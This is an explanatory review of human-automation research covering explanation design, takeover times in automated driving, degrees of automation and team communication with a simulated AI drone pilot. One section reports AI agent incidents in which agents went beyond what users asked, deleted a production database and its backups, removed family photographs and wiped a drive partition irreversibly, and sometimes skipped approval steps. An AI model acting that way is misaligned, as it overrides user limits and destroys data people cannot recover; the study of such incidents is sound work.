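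Suppose the pump's software distinguishes eight equally likely patient conditions, and raises the dose in four of them and keeps it steady in the other four. An explanation that names the exact condition contains 3 bits of detail, but only 1 bit is about the dose. An explanation that names only the group of four contains just that 1 bit, so the nurse can predict the dose equally well from a third as much detail.

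In experiments with two simple tasks, one about moving through a grid and the other about collecting coloured samples, people reported higher workload when explanations were more complex. They also better understood which features mattered to the system when the explanation predicted the system's values more accurately. A second measure, about the system's behaviour, was linked to accuracy only in the grid task. The researchers suspect that the explanations in the colour task were too visually complicated.

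The systems in these experiments were working properly, so the result is limited evidence about failures. The short explanation is enough to predict what a working pump will do, but if the software has assigned the patient to the wrong condition, the nurse needs the detail that the explanation left out. Diagnosing a fault can therefore require information that would only be a burden during normal operation.

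Extra information can also make no measurable difference. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues at NASA asked ten drone pilots each to supervise four simulated drones mapping a wildfire. In half the trials, an assistant showed a risk score from 0 to 100, recommended responses when a failing battery or worsening weather raised the risk, and gave its reasons if the pilot typed "why". The assistant made no significant difference to workload, situation awareness, trust or performance, although there were signs that the pilots preferred having it. With ten participants, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The pilots' workload was also low without the assistant, so there was little for it to reduce.

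### AI agents that act between check-ins

An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as writing and running code or buying things online, towards a goal that a user has set. The user often sees only the start and the end of the work. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied what goes wrong between agents and people in 695 incidents from two public databases. They coded 453 incidents as low autonomy, where the user took part in each step, and 242 as high autonomy, where the agent led the work and the user only delegated, approved or observed.

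They sorted the failures into 12 types, which they call failure modes. These are different from an autopilot's operating modes. One incident can involve several failure modes.

| When it arises | Failure | Incidents | Of these, high autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the work | People do not know they are dealing with an AI, or in what role | 88 | 25 |
| | People cannot tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 224 | 40 |
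| | People cannot see what the agent is doing, has done or will do | 38 | 19 |
| | People cannot easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 36 |
| | The agent goes beyond what the user asked | 261 | 91 |
| When something is wrong | Nobody notices the error before it has effects | 152 | 38 |
| | People see the failure but have no time to stop it | 60 | 54 |
| | An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a human fails | 42 | 17 |
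| | People cannot undo or correct the result | 42 | 20 |
| Over time | The agent's behaviour drifts from its role or the user's wishes | 56 | 13 |
| | Permission given for one purpose extends to others | 44 | 28 |
| | People come to depend on the agent in harmful ways | 54 | 5 |

The counts cover only reported incidents, so they do not show how often each failure happens. The list of 12 types looks fairly complete. The researchers checked a random sample of 280 records that their search had not selected and found 23 relevant incidents, all of which fitted the 12 types.

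All 12 types occur at both levels of autonomy, but they take different forms. Wang and colleagues conclude that what people can know, see, stop and undo when an agent fails depends heavily on how an organisation deploys it, not only on the underlying model. The most important factor is how much the agent completes before a person is next involved.

Their cases include an example of each of the four. A coding agent from the company Lovable wrote an access check with reversed logic, and more than 170 applications shipped with the flaw before anyone knew. A user who asked Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs was gone. A Cursor coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds, too fast for anyone to stop it. While clearing one project's temporary files, Google's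 Antigravity agent deleted a whole drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, so the user could not undo it.

If the desktop agent had listed the folders it was about to delete and waited for approval, the user could have caught the mistake even with the same model. This makes the conclusion plausible, but the incidents are not a test of it, because the researchers compared different systems in different circumstances and nobody ran one agent on the same task in two configurations. A better model might also make fewer of these mistakes. Wang and colleagues point out that an approval step can fail, because the agent may skip it, it may be missing for the one action that matters, or people may come to approve requests without examining them.

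A cockpit crew diagnoses a failure while it is still developing. With an agent, the damage is often already done, and the person has to reconstruct which files the agent changed, in what order, and what else it touched. An agent can often produce an explanation when asked, but it comes from the system that has just failed, so the user needs a separate record of the agent's actions to check it against. After the nine-second deletion, the Cursor agent wrote "I violated every principle I was given", which does not identify what was lost or how to restore it.

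Incident databases are a poor source of information on how people work out what a system is doing, because they record the interaction between person and agent less consistently than most other details. Laboratory tests of agents do not provide this information either, since they usually score whether the model behaved safely and leave out what its user could see.

### What to show before, during and after a failure

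A person needs different information at each point, and showing all of it on one screen would recreate the stream of messages that the Air France crew faced.

Before a failure, a system should show its current mode, what would make it change mode, and how close it is to its limits. The nuclear experiments suggest putting this information on the display people already use for the work, next to the things it refers to. It should be brief, because people read it while doing other tasks. An agent should also list any action it cannot undo and wait for approval before taking it. If it asks about every small step, people will stop reading the requests, so it should ask only about deletions, payments, messages to outsiders and similar actions.

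During a failure, the first line of the display should name the cause or, if the cause is unknown, the input the system has stopped relying on. The second should list what the system is no longer doing. The display can leave out consequences until someone asks for them. A wrong diagnosis could lead a person to work on the wrong fault, so the display should also show the system's confidence in its diagnosis and keep the raw readings easy to access.

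When a system rejects the data behind its advice, it should hide that advice until the person asks for it again. The BEA questioned whether the flight director should have come back by itself. When an alarm loses its data, the system should show that the alarm is unavailable, because people may take silence to mean that the danger has passed.

After a failure there is time for detail, and the people who repair the damage need a full record of what the system did, in order, with the inputs it used and its reasons at the time. For an agent, the record should also show which actions can still be reversed, and it should be stored where the agent cannot alter or delete it.

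A shorter version of the same record helps anyone who joins partway through the incident. The Air France captain walked into a cockpit full of alarms and had to rely on two colleagues who did not understand the situation themselves. A four-line summary on a screen would have shown him the sequence: speed readings rejected, autopilot off, climb of 3,000 feet, stall warning for 54 seconds.

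## Taking control back, and how much to automate beforehand

A person who has found the fault, or has run out of time to look for it, may have to do the system's work by hand. This is harder than continuing work they were already doing, because they have to learn the situation after the takeover starts. If a car has been driving itself, for example, the person taking over has to work out how fast the car behind is approaching and what to do at the next junction while the car keeps moving. Someone who had been driving for an hour would already know both.

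Operators also lose manual skill, as Bainbridge warned. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, lists fading manual skills, complacency and lost situation awareness among the problems that often arise in highly automated systems. People can lose awareness within minutes of handing over a task, but they can rebuild much of it by looking around. Skill fades over months or years, and nobody can recover it during an emergency. Each loss makes the other worse, because a person who has to think about how to work the controls has less attention for the situation.

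Automated systems tend to hand over control when conditions become difficult, so the person often has to take over when the task is hardest and there is little time to act.

### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. Take-over time was measured from the car's request to take over, or from the critical event if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies reported 520 average take-over times for different groups and conditions. These had a mean of 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

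Much of that range comes from differences in how long drivers had to take over. In the study with the longest average, the car gave a 60-second countdown, and drivers used about 20 seconds of it. When people have time to spare, they check the mirrors and adjust their seat before taking the wheel. So the average of 2.72 seconds reflects both how fast drivers can respond and how fast they think they need to.

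The table shows how much the average changed when researchers compared two conditions within the same experiment.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 s longer | six or more |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | 1.19 s longer | five or fewer |
| Other traffic nearby | 0.49 s longer | five or fewer |
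| Hands-free visual task, such as watching a mounted screen | 0.29 s longer | six or more |
| Request by sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal only | 1.41 s shorter | five or fewer |
| Driver could anticipate the request | 0.54 s shorter | five or fewer |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 s shorter | six or more |

These differences do not simply add up, and they shrink when the situation is urgent. Using a statistical model that holds the other conditions fixed, Zhang and colleagues estimated that an urgent takeover takes 2.15 seconds on average with no device in the hand and 2.71 seconds with one, a difference of 0.56 seconds. Age had no consistent effect, even in experiments that compared people in their twenties with people of about seventy.

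The average response time is a poor guide to how much warning a car should give, because the slowest drivers are the most likely to crash. Most drivers respond fairly quickly, but a few take much longer. Some studies also left out drivers who never responded, which makes their averages too short. One earlier review judged anything under seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another judged ten seconds adequate. Zhang and colleagues declined to recommend a safe figure, since a crash may come from an extreme case, such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

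Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* and similarly concluded that no single takeover time suits all drivers and situations. They also pointed to a gap between simulators and real cars. Nearly all the studies in the 2019 analysis used simulators, but the average takeover time was 1.14 seconds in 1,143 takeovers that four car manufacturers reported. Those drivers may have been watching the road more closely than people in a simulator with a film to watch, so the gap does not show that simulators exaggerate takeover times.

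### Why hands on the wheel are not control

Researchers disagree about when a takeover is complete. Some count it as complete when the driver first touches the wheel or presses a button. Others wait for the first deliberate input, which they usually define as turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake more than 10% of the way. Liang and colleagues prefer the later point. They cite evidence that the time to get hands and feet into position hardly varies between situations, perhaps because that movement is largely a reflex. Only the later measure includes the time a driver spends understanding the road.

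Even a deliberate input only begins to bring the car under control. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected recordings of 16,446 takeovers on real roads by 364 drivers of cars with level 2 automation. They examined changes in time to collision, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 40 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of 4 seconds.

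In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the disengagement than in the five seconds before. Where drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after they had control. Wang and Zhou estimate that the danger typically took about 2.1 seconds to pass, and that in about a quarter of cases it lasted more than five seconds.

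A falling time to collision does not mean that the driver is failing. Wang and Zhou show that it keeps falling until the driver is braking harder than the vehicle ahead by more than

closing speed² ÷ distance

In the example this is 100 ÷ 40, or 2.5 metres per second squared. If the driver brakes at 2 metres per second squared instead, the gap stops shrinking at 15 metres, but the time to collision drops to about 3.9 seconds before it rises. So although the recordings show that safety margins often shrink after a takeover, they do not show that manual control was worse than leaving the automation on. In many cases, drivers probably took over because the gap was already closing too fast.

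These drivers were also better prepared than most. They took over without being asked, so they had already seen a reason to step in, and in two thirds of the cases with braking or steering, they had started before the system disengaged. A driver who looks up from a phone still has to notice the problem and begin to respond.

A fast takeover can be a bad sign. Zhang and colleagues mention several studies in which drivers who were short of time or under a heavy mental load responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. The pilot flying Air France 447 likewise took the stick promptly and pulled the aircraft into a climb that led to the stall.

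### Degree of automation

How well a person takes over depends partly on what they were doing beforehand, which designers decide when they choose how much to automate. In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided tasks into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine can do more or less of the work at each stage. For a patient with unstable blood pressure, automation could flag an abnormal reading, work out the likely cause, recommend a dose or deliver the dose through a pump.

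One system has a higher degree of automation than another if it does more of the work at the same stage, if it also covers later stages, or both. This definition ranks many systems, but it does not measure how far apart they are, and it leaves some pairs unranked. For example, it does not rank a system that makes the whole diagnosis and leaves the treatment to the doctor against one that helps a little with both.

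In a classic 1995 experiment, Endsley and Kiris had people do a navigation task with an expert system that took over more or less of the decision depending on the condition. The system then failed, and the participants had to decide alone. Those who had left the whole decision to it were slower and had lower situation awareness than those who had been deciding for themselves. They had mostly taken in the information but understood it less well.

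Distraction cannot easily explain this loss, because the participants had only one task. They also reported no difference in workload between conditions. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss to participants watching the system's answer arrive instead of working on the information themselves. The loss was smaller at intermediate levels of automation, where people still took part in the decision. This became the basis for the common advice that an intermediate level of automation is best.

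### What 18 experiments found together

More generally, a higher degree of automation (DOA) should improve performance and reduce work while the system is running properly, but lead to a worse result when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because the higher a tree is, the harder it falls. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, give the example of a computer aid that helps surgeons find their way during an operation. A more automated aid should make surgeons faster and more accurate while it works, but leave them worse off if it makes an error.

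In 2014 Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues tested the idea by combining 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Because the experiments measured such different things, the researchers ranked the systems in each one by degree of automation and again by result, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed. They averaged this agreement across the experiments.

The figure is a rank correlation called Kendall's tau. It is +1 if every increase in automation goes with a higher result, −1 if every increase goes with a lower one, and 0 if there is no pattern. With three systems there are three pairs to compare. If the more automated system scores higher in two pairs and lower in the third, tau is (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or about +.33.

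| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +.51 | < .001 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −.34 | .031 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | .049 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −.24 | .056 |

All four results are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, and the benefit in normal operation is by far the strongest. The reduction in workload is just short of statistical significance at the usual .05 level. With more automation, workload fell in six experiments, did not change in four and rose in two.

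The evidence that more automation worsens performance after a failure is weaker than it looks. Five of the nine experiments found that people did worse with more automation, three found essentially no effect, and one found that they did better. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. This is defensible because they had a prediction, but two-tailed tests would double the p-values, leaving only the benefit in normal running significant.

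Rankings also leave out the size of an effect, so a correlation of −.34 doesn't show whether people took one second longer or one minute longer. Because the researchers treated any nonsignificant difference as a tie, a small experiment with a real effect could count as showing none.

### The boundary between analysing and choosing

Onnasch and her colleagues then looked for conditions that made the trade-off worse. They singled out six experiments comparing automation that only gathers and analyses information with automation that also selects an action. In these, automation's correlation with performance rose to +.68 during normal running and was −.90 after a failure.

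They concluded that people become much more vulnerable to a failure when the system starts choosing for them. People who have to choose must think through the situation, and they need that thinking when the system stops. Results from the air traffic control study by Griffiths and colleagues fit this account, since students reacted later to missed conflicts when the automation had been resolving conflicts for them.

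The figure of −.90 needs care because only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a failure, and the researchers looked for the boundary after they had seen the overall results. The hypothesis that the risk jumps at exactly that point is plausible and has a good explanation, but there is too little data to confirm it.

The boundary also comes earlier than many designers might assume, because a system that recommends an action and waits for a person to approve it has already made the choice. The person is still in charge but may not think about the alternatives.

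### The dispute over professional operators

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, looked separately at the other four and found little sign of a trade-off. Two of those four used military staff on tasks outside their normal work, one used airline pilots, and one used air traffic controllers. Only the experiment with controllers measured performance after a failure, and it found no significant effect on any measure.

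Besides criticizing the choice of participants, they argue that there may be no single degree of automation to choose, because real plants and aircraft contain many automatic devices that people switch on in different combinations. They cite a US aviation working group which found that several airlines had written policies around fixed levels of automation, then dropped them because the autopilot, automatic thrust and flight computer cannot be ranked on a single scale. The two researchers accept that the lumberjack effect may hold for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but they doubt that it is any use in designing a nuclear control room.

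Jamieson and Skraaning also ran an experiment in which eight crews of licensed nuclear operators worked in a realistic simulator with a computerised aid for carrying out test procedures. The aid had four settings, from fully manual upwards. During each scenario a valve stuck open. Crews with more automation were no worse at dealing with the valve, and they did better on a questionnaire used to measure situation awareness. The researchers concluded that "the lumberjack model has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

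Wickens and colleagues replied in 2020 with five objections:

- The valve failed, but the computerised aid kept working. The lumberjack effect is about what happens when the automation itself fails.
- The awareness questionnaire asked crews which plant readings were important. A crew can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether it is open.
- The operators rated themselves as more out of the loop with more automation, and the researchers gave this too little weight.
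- Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference.
- The study did not measure normal performance, so it could not test for a trade-off between normal running and failure.

The objection about sample size matters most for interpreting the experiment. With eight crews, a difference has to be large and consistent to be statistically significant, so not finding one is weak evidence that none exists. Wickens and colleagues acknowledged that few studies had tested professionals in realistic settings and said that the question remained open there. They did not claim that the experiment proved them right.

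Skraaning and Jamieson continued the argument in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, where they called for a clearer definition of automation failure and proposed 13 categories. In her 2024 reply, Endsley agreed with four of the five objections but rejected the one about the valve, because many real automation failures begin with a fault in equipment the automation depends on.

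She added her own criticisms. The crews met a stuck valve in every scenario, so they probably expected one after the first. They answered the awareness questionnaire at the end, when they may already have worked out what had happened. They had no competing task, and the display may have shown clearly what the aid was doing, which can reduce the harm. She also argued that a few experiments without the lumberjack effect do not refute it, because it predicts only that failures are more likely to go badly with more automation.

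Endsley's positive evidence is less convincing than her criticisms. She noted a trend in the experiment with 20 air traffic controllers towards better performance by hand than with an unreliable aid, but the p-value was .14. If small samples make Jamieson and Skraaning's null result unreliable, they make this trend unreliable too. She also classified 58% of 26 aviation accidents and incidents as involving a loss of awareness or being out of the loop. This shows that experienced crews lose track of automated systems, but not that they would have done better with less automation, because the list contains no flights on which the automation failed and the crew coped.

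### What is settled

Everyone in the dispute agrees that automation can leave a person less able to take over a simple task, and that researchers have run very few good tests with professionals. Accidents have shown that experienced people can be out of the loop when they need to take over.

It is still unclear whether, and by how much, a higher degree of automation makes takeovers worse for trained operators in realistic work. It is also unclear where the boundary between analysing and choosing lies, and what effect an automatic aid has when it keeps working while something else fails. The nuclear experiment is better evidence on this last question than on the one it was designed to answer. Its result is consistent with Bainbridge's account of pilots who planned more deeply in an emergency when the autopilot was on.

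Organisations have to choose how much to automate before researchers resolve this. Where a bad takeover could kill someone, it makes sense to assume that the trade-off exists. The evidence against it among professionals consists of one experiment with 20 controllers and one with eight crews, both too small to rule out a harmful effect.

### Automating less

The most direct response is to leave the choice of action to a person, which Onnasch and her colleagues recommend where returning to manual control is a serious concern. They also doubt the older advice that a medium degree of automation is best, since they found no degree below which automation was free of risk. Each increase in automation brought some benefit and some drawback.

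Whether automation is worth the worse takeovers it causes depends on how often the system fails and how much harm a bad takeover does. Suppose a pump that sets its own dose would prevent 30 of nurses' dosing mistakes a year but would fail five times a year. Nurses who normally set the dose themselves mishandle 20% of failures, and nurses who never do so mishandle 60%. Automating the dosing then leads to two extra mishandled failures a year (5 × 0.4). The automatic pump is still the better choice unless a mishandled failure does more than 15 times as much harm as an ordinary dosing mistake. If the pump failed fifty times a year, that threshold would fall to 1.5 times.

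The figures are invented, but the calculation shows why the answer differs between systems and which numbers an organisation needs. The organisation will usually know how many mistakes the automation prevents, but rarely how much worse its staff would do after a failure.

Evidence is mixed for the common expectation that automating less means more work. Brown, Folger and colleagues (2021), in *Task Handoff Between Humans and Automation*, asked 20 military officers to fight simulated forest fires with an automated partner, which was really a person following a script. As the partner became more capable, the officers gave it more tasks but rated their own workload the same. The scenarios also changed from round to round, so the better partner may have been offsetting harder work. Even so, an organisation that hopes to cut workload by automating more should measure whether workload falls.

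Less automation does not help where people cannot do the task well enough or fast enough by hand. For those tasks, the designer can try to give people more time to take over. Zhang and colleagues suggest better sensors that detect trouble sooner, and would not let drivers use handheld devices if an urgent takeover is possible.

### Varying the automation

Adaptive automation changes how much is automated while the system is running, in response to triggers such as poor performance or high workload. It can take work from an overloaded person and return some to a person with too little to do, which keeps them involved. In principle, people get the benefits of high automation when they need it most without being out of the loop for hours.

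O'Hara and Higgins reviewed research on adaptive automation for possible use in nuclear plants. They found that it generally improved people's performance and their understanding of the automation. It also helped people recognise failures and recover from them, though research on this was limited. It worked better when it followed the etiquette that crew members use with each other, for instance about when to interrupt. The review found little guidance for designers and lists the need for adaptive systems in real operation among the remaining gaps.

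A system that takes over more work whenever a person is busy does the most when a failure is hardest to handle. If that system itself fails then, the person gets the extra work back while still overloaded. Handing work to people during quiet periods avoids this and maintains their awareness and some of their skill.

Liang and colleagues propose adapting the warning instead of the automation. The car would predict how long this driver needs in this situation, and add a buffer:

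time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

Liang and colleagues cite an experiment that shows why a prediction could help. Young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds on average to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic, so a fixed warning leaves less spare time on a full road than on an empty one. Because the prediction will sometimes be wrong, it needs a buffer, which should be larger where a slow driver would be in danger. The buffer should still have a limit, since drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. This is a proposal drawn from many studies of fixed warnings, and Liang and colleagues call for further investigation.

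### Practising by hand

Of these choices, only practice deals directly with lost skill. Even if a system has to choose and carry out the action, people can do the task by hand at regular intervals, when a mistake would do little harm.

The evidence that practice works comes mostly from short experiments. In the driving studies, the second takeover was about one second faster than the first, a large gain when the average was 2.72 seconds. Some of that gain probably came from expectation, because a person who has just had one takeover request will be waiting for another. Drivers who could anticipate a request for other reasons were about half a second faster. The studies also compared takeovers within only one or two sessions, so they don't show how often people need to practise to keep a skill for years.

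The meta-analysis of 18 experiments doesn't help here either, because participants never experienced an automation failure during training. Its figure for performance after a failure therefore applies only to unprepared people. Training might weaken the trade-off, which is one possible reason the nuclear crews did well.

Zhang and colleagues concluded that effort would be better spent on preparing and training drivers to take over than on inventing new kinds of takeover request. In other work, practice should cover the conditions in which the system is likely to hand back control. The Air France pilot, for example, had to fly by hand at high altitude, which he had not practised. A nurse who sets a dose by hand once a month for a stable patient stays somewhat familiar with the controls, but she also needs to practise with a simulated patient whose blood pressure is falling.

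## Repairing the failure with the rest of the team

The nurse's intervention continues after she has taken over and set the dose by hand. The doctor has to hear what happened, the pharmacy has to send another syringe, and somebody has to decide whether the patient can still go for his scan at noon. The nurse has to discuss each of these while she watches the patient's blood pressure.

### What a message costs

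People who repair a failure together ask for information, pass it on, check that others have understood it, and change their plans. Each message takes time to write or say, and takes up the attention of whoever receives it. Researchers call this communication overhead. If a message takes ten seconds to write and five to read, sending it to one colleague takes 15 seconds of the team's time, and sending it to four takes 30, when all of them may be busy.

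The time and effort that communication takes depend partly on who starts the exchange. A team member can push information by telling a colleague something before they ask, or pull it by asking. Pulling usually takes more time and effort because it requires a question and an answer, and the person who asked has to wait. But pushing helps only if the sender knows what the colleague needs. A nurse who gives the doctor the latest pressure reading and the time the pump stopped saves him two questions. If she also reads out the pump's serial number, she wastes his attention and her own.

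People who know each other's jobs well can coordinate with few messages, because they can predict what a colleague will do or need. On the podcast MindWorks, Nancy Cooke, who studies teams at Arizona State University, and Daniel Serfaty discussed how members of good teams talked less than members of poor teams because they spoke only about the important parts of a situation. Talking less is not always safe, however. *Coordination, Overload and Team Performance* (1998) found that the amount management teams communicated predicted both their coordination and their overload, but only coordination predicted their success.

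### The drone crews at Arizona State University

Cooke and her colleagues have run a series of experiments on how crews of a simulated drone cope with failures. *Communication Strategies in Human-Autonomy Teams During Technological Failures*, by Harrison and colleagues, gives the most detailed results on communication.

Each crew had to photograph targets on the ground. The navigator planned the route and told the pilot each waypoint's name and its limits on speed, altitude and distance. The pilot flew the drone and agreed on an altitude and airspeed with the photographer to suit the camera. The photographer took the picture and told the others whether it was good. They communicated only by text chat. Nobody could see all the information, so a crew had to exchange messages to photograph even one target.

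The navigator and photographer believed that the pilot was an AI, but it was a trained experimenter in another room who followed a script with a limited vocabulary. The script imitated an AI pilot that other researchers had built, and it allowed the experimenter to make the same mistakes with every crew. AI pilots in this line of research also fail without a script, and *Evaluating sociotechnical dynamics in a simulated remotely-piloted aircraft system* analysed four of these unplanned failures.

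The 44 participants, aged 18 to 36, formed 22 crews. Each crew flew ten 40-minute missions in two seven-hour sessions, one to two weeks apart. The first mission had no failures. In each later mission, a display failed at one target and the AI pilot failed at another. To overcome a failure, the crew had to get a good photograph of the target within a time limit.

Only the pilot had flight controls, so the participants could never take over and had to make every repair through messages. This makes the experiment useful for studying coordination, but of little use for studying failures in which a person can resume the work by hand.

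### Six failures and who repairs them

In a display failure, which the researchers call an automation failure, part of a crew member's screen went blank. In an AI failure, which they call an autonomy failure, the equipment worked but the AI pilot misunderstood a message or acted at the wrong time. The table lists the three versions of each in order of severity.

| Failure | What happens | Who must act | Repair |
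|---|---|---|---|
| Display 1 | The photographer's screen loses the drone's status, including the time, distance and bearing to the waypoint | Photographer | Gets the readings from the pilot |
| Display 2 | The pilot's screen loses altitude and airspeed | Photographer | Sends the readings to the pilot |
| Display 3 | The pilot's screen loses altitude, airspeed, and the time, distance and bearing to the target | Photographer and navigator | Both send the pilot information |
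| AI 1 | The pilot keeps asking a question that a crew member has answered | The person the pilot is asking | Sends the information for the next target |
| AI 2 | The pilot flies on before the photographer has taken the picture | Photographer or navigator | Notices, and directs the pilot back |
| AI 3 | The pilot misunderstands a message and, for example, sets the altitude for the wrong target | Photographer or navigator | The photographer repeats the altitude, or the navigator sends the information for the next target |

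The researchers planned repairs in which the photographer had to act in all three display failures and the navigator in only one. But the navigator's screen also showed altitude and airspeed, so a navigator who realised what the pilot was missing could probably have helped with the second failure too.

Either the photographer or the navigator can repair the second and third AI failures, so neither is clearly responsible. If each assumes the other will call the pilot back, the drone keeps flying away from the target.

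### How much the crews communicated

Harrison and colleagues counted status updates, suggestions and plans as pushes, and repeated requests and questions about a colleague's status as pulls. They divided the counts by the minutes the crew spent in each situation. They then compared eight high-performing, seven medium-performing and seven low-performing crews, grouped by mission score, efficiency at photographing targets, and number of failures overcome.

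| Messages per minute | No failure | Display failure | AI failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes, high-performing crews | 1.18 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| Pushes, medium-performing crews | 1.12 | 1.43 | 1.57 |
| Pushes, low-performing crews | 0.94 | 1.42 | 1.50 |
| Pulls, high-performing crews | 0.81 | 1.22 | 1.63 |
| Pulls, medium-performing crews | 0.68 | 1.04 | 1.26 |
| Pulls, low-performing crews | 0.85 | 1.35 | 1.39 |

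Failures made every group communicate more. Counting both pushes and pulls, a high-performing crew sent one message every 30 seconds in routine work and one every 16 seconds during an AI failure. Over five minutes, that adds eight or nine messages that people had to write and read while the drone kept moving.

The high-performing crews also pushed more as the failures became harder to repair. Their rate rose by 0.41 a minute in a display failure and by another 0.45 in an AI failure. Low-performing crews pushed more in any failure than in routine work, but their rates in display and AI failures did not differ significantly.

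The number of questions good crews asked doubled as failures became more complex. The researchers had expected them to ask fewer, since volunteering information (a push) takes less effort than asking for it (a pull). Pushes made up 59% of good crews' messages in routine work and 56% in AI failures. Crews replaced pulls with pushes only in missions 4 and 8, which combined the most severe display failure with the most severe AI failure.

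This seems to conflict with the finding that good teams talk less. Harrison and colleagues suggest that a team's shared understanding of the work may not cover an unusual situation. A photographer who knows the routine can predict what the pilot needs in normal flight, but not what the pilot has lost when the screen goes blank, so somebody has to ask.

Practice helped during both routine work and failures. Pushing rose over the nine missions with failures, apart from a dip in the first mission after the break between sessions. Pulling fell only slightly.

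### What the counts leave out

The results do not show that pushing information made crews successful. The number of failures overcome was part of the measure of high performance, so some link between the groups and their behaviour in failures is to be expected. Harrison and colleagues also note that better crews may have had more attention to spare for writing messages. They checked whether better crews were simply more talkative, and found no difference between the groups in total chat messages (p = .80).

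The rise in pulls is harder to interpret because the counts included the pilot's messages. When the pilot repeated a question that somebody had already answered, each repeat presumably counted as a pull. Part of the increase during AI failures may therefore come from the script rather than from the participants.

The researchers counted messages, which do not always reflect workload. A question that the photographer types as the target slips out of range may take much more effort than a status update that the navigator types from memory. Lematta (2019), in *Exploratory Team Cognition and Resilience in Human Agent Teaming*, a master's thesis on the same crews, mentions that participants completed a workload questionnaire after missions 1 and 5. Neither the thesis nor the study by Harrison and colleagues reports the answers. The answers would have covered a whole mission, so they could not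 have shown how hard people worked during the few minutes of a failure.

The crews also communicated by text and were new to the task. The Association for Psychological Science's *Quality Beats Quantity in Team Communications* reports that Marlow and colleagues linked better communication to better performance in teams that met face to face or knew each other, but not in virtual or unfamiliar teams. Results from text chat may therefore not carry over to an experienced cockpit crew or a hospital ward.

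### Why the AI failures were harder to repair

Crews recovered better from display failures than from AI failures. Demir, McNeese and colleagues, in *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams*, timed how long the 22 crews took to find a new way of working and then to carry it out. They offer three possible reasons for the difference:

- Display failures were more obvious, because at least one crew member was in contact with the others about them.
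- The pilot's odd behaviour took longer to recognise as a fault.
- Participants trusted the AI too much and themselves too little, so they let the failure continue.

In *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, Cooke reports that when a screen went blank, crews worked around it by sending each other the missing information. When the AI pilot failed, the only thing that worked was to keep "badgering" it, and many crews gave up and flew on without the photograph. Some participants thought the mistake must be theirs because the AI ought to know the task better than a beginner. Someone who believes this will probably rewrite the message instead of questioning the pilot, and may not tell the other crew member that anything is wrong.

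Lematta points out that the pilot also never confirmed that it had understood a message. A human pilot would normally repeat the altitude back. Because this pilot didn't, the photographer had to watch the altitude reading to find out whether the instruction had worked. This is the burden of an opaque system discussed earlier, occurring here in the middle of a conversation.

McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the role of trust in human-autonomy teaming*, found that trust in the AI pilot declined over time, as the failures accumulated, and was lowest in the low-performing crews. This does not show whether low trust led to poor performance or resulted from it. It also isn't independent support for the other findings, because all these analyses use the same 22 crews.

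Two of the three AI failures in the experiment could also happen to a current AI agent, which can move on before a colleague is ready or apply a correct instruction to the wrong item. The third, in which the AI pilot needed the same answer five times, looks dated because the pilot had a limited vocabulary. Current agents understand ordinary language much better and should seldom need such repetition.

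### Rigid and flexible crews

Earlier experiments in the series looked at the pattern of communication as well as its amount. In *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations*, Demir, McNeese and Cooke (2019) review three experiments, the last of which is the one with 22 crews. They recorded which crew members sent a message in each minute of a mission and calculated how predictable the pattern was. They expressed this as a percentage called determinism, which rises when the same patterns recur in long sequences. Crews are rigid when determinism is high and unstable when it is very low.

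In the first experiment the pilot was always another participant, but some crews believed it was an AI. Those crews communicated more predictably, planned less, photographed targets less efficiently, and reported a lower workload. They may have felt less busy partly because they were planning less, so a low reported workload does not necessarily mean that a team is working well.

The second experiment compared three kinds of pilot, with ten crews for each:

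| Pilot | Communication | Determinism in one example crew | Overcoming unexpected problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working AI program | Rigid | 52% | Worse |
| A participant new to the task | Unstable | 34% | Worse |
| An experienced experimenter | In between | 47% | Best |

The AI pilot could communicate its own needs but did not anticipate those of its teammates. Crews with the AI pilot requested more information than they volunteered, and Lematta notes that the human members seemed to copy its failure to anticipate. The researchers call this entrainment, in which one member's way of communicating changes how the whole team communicates.

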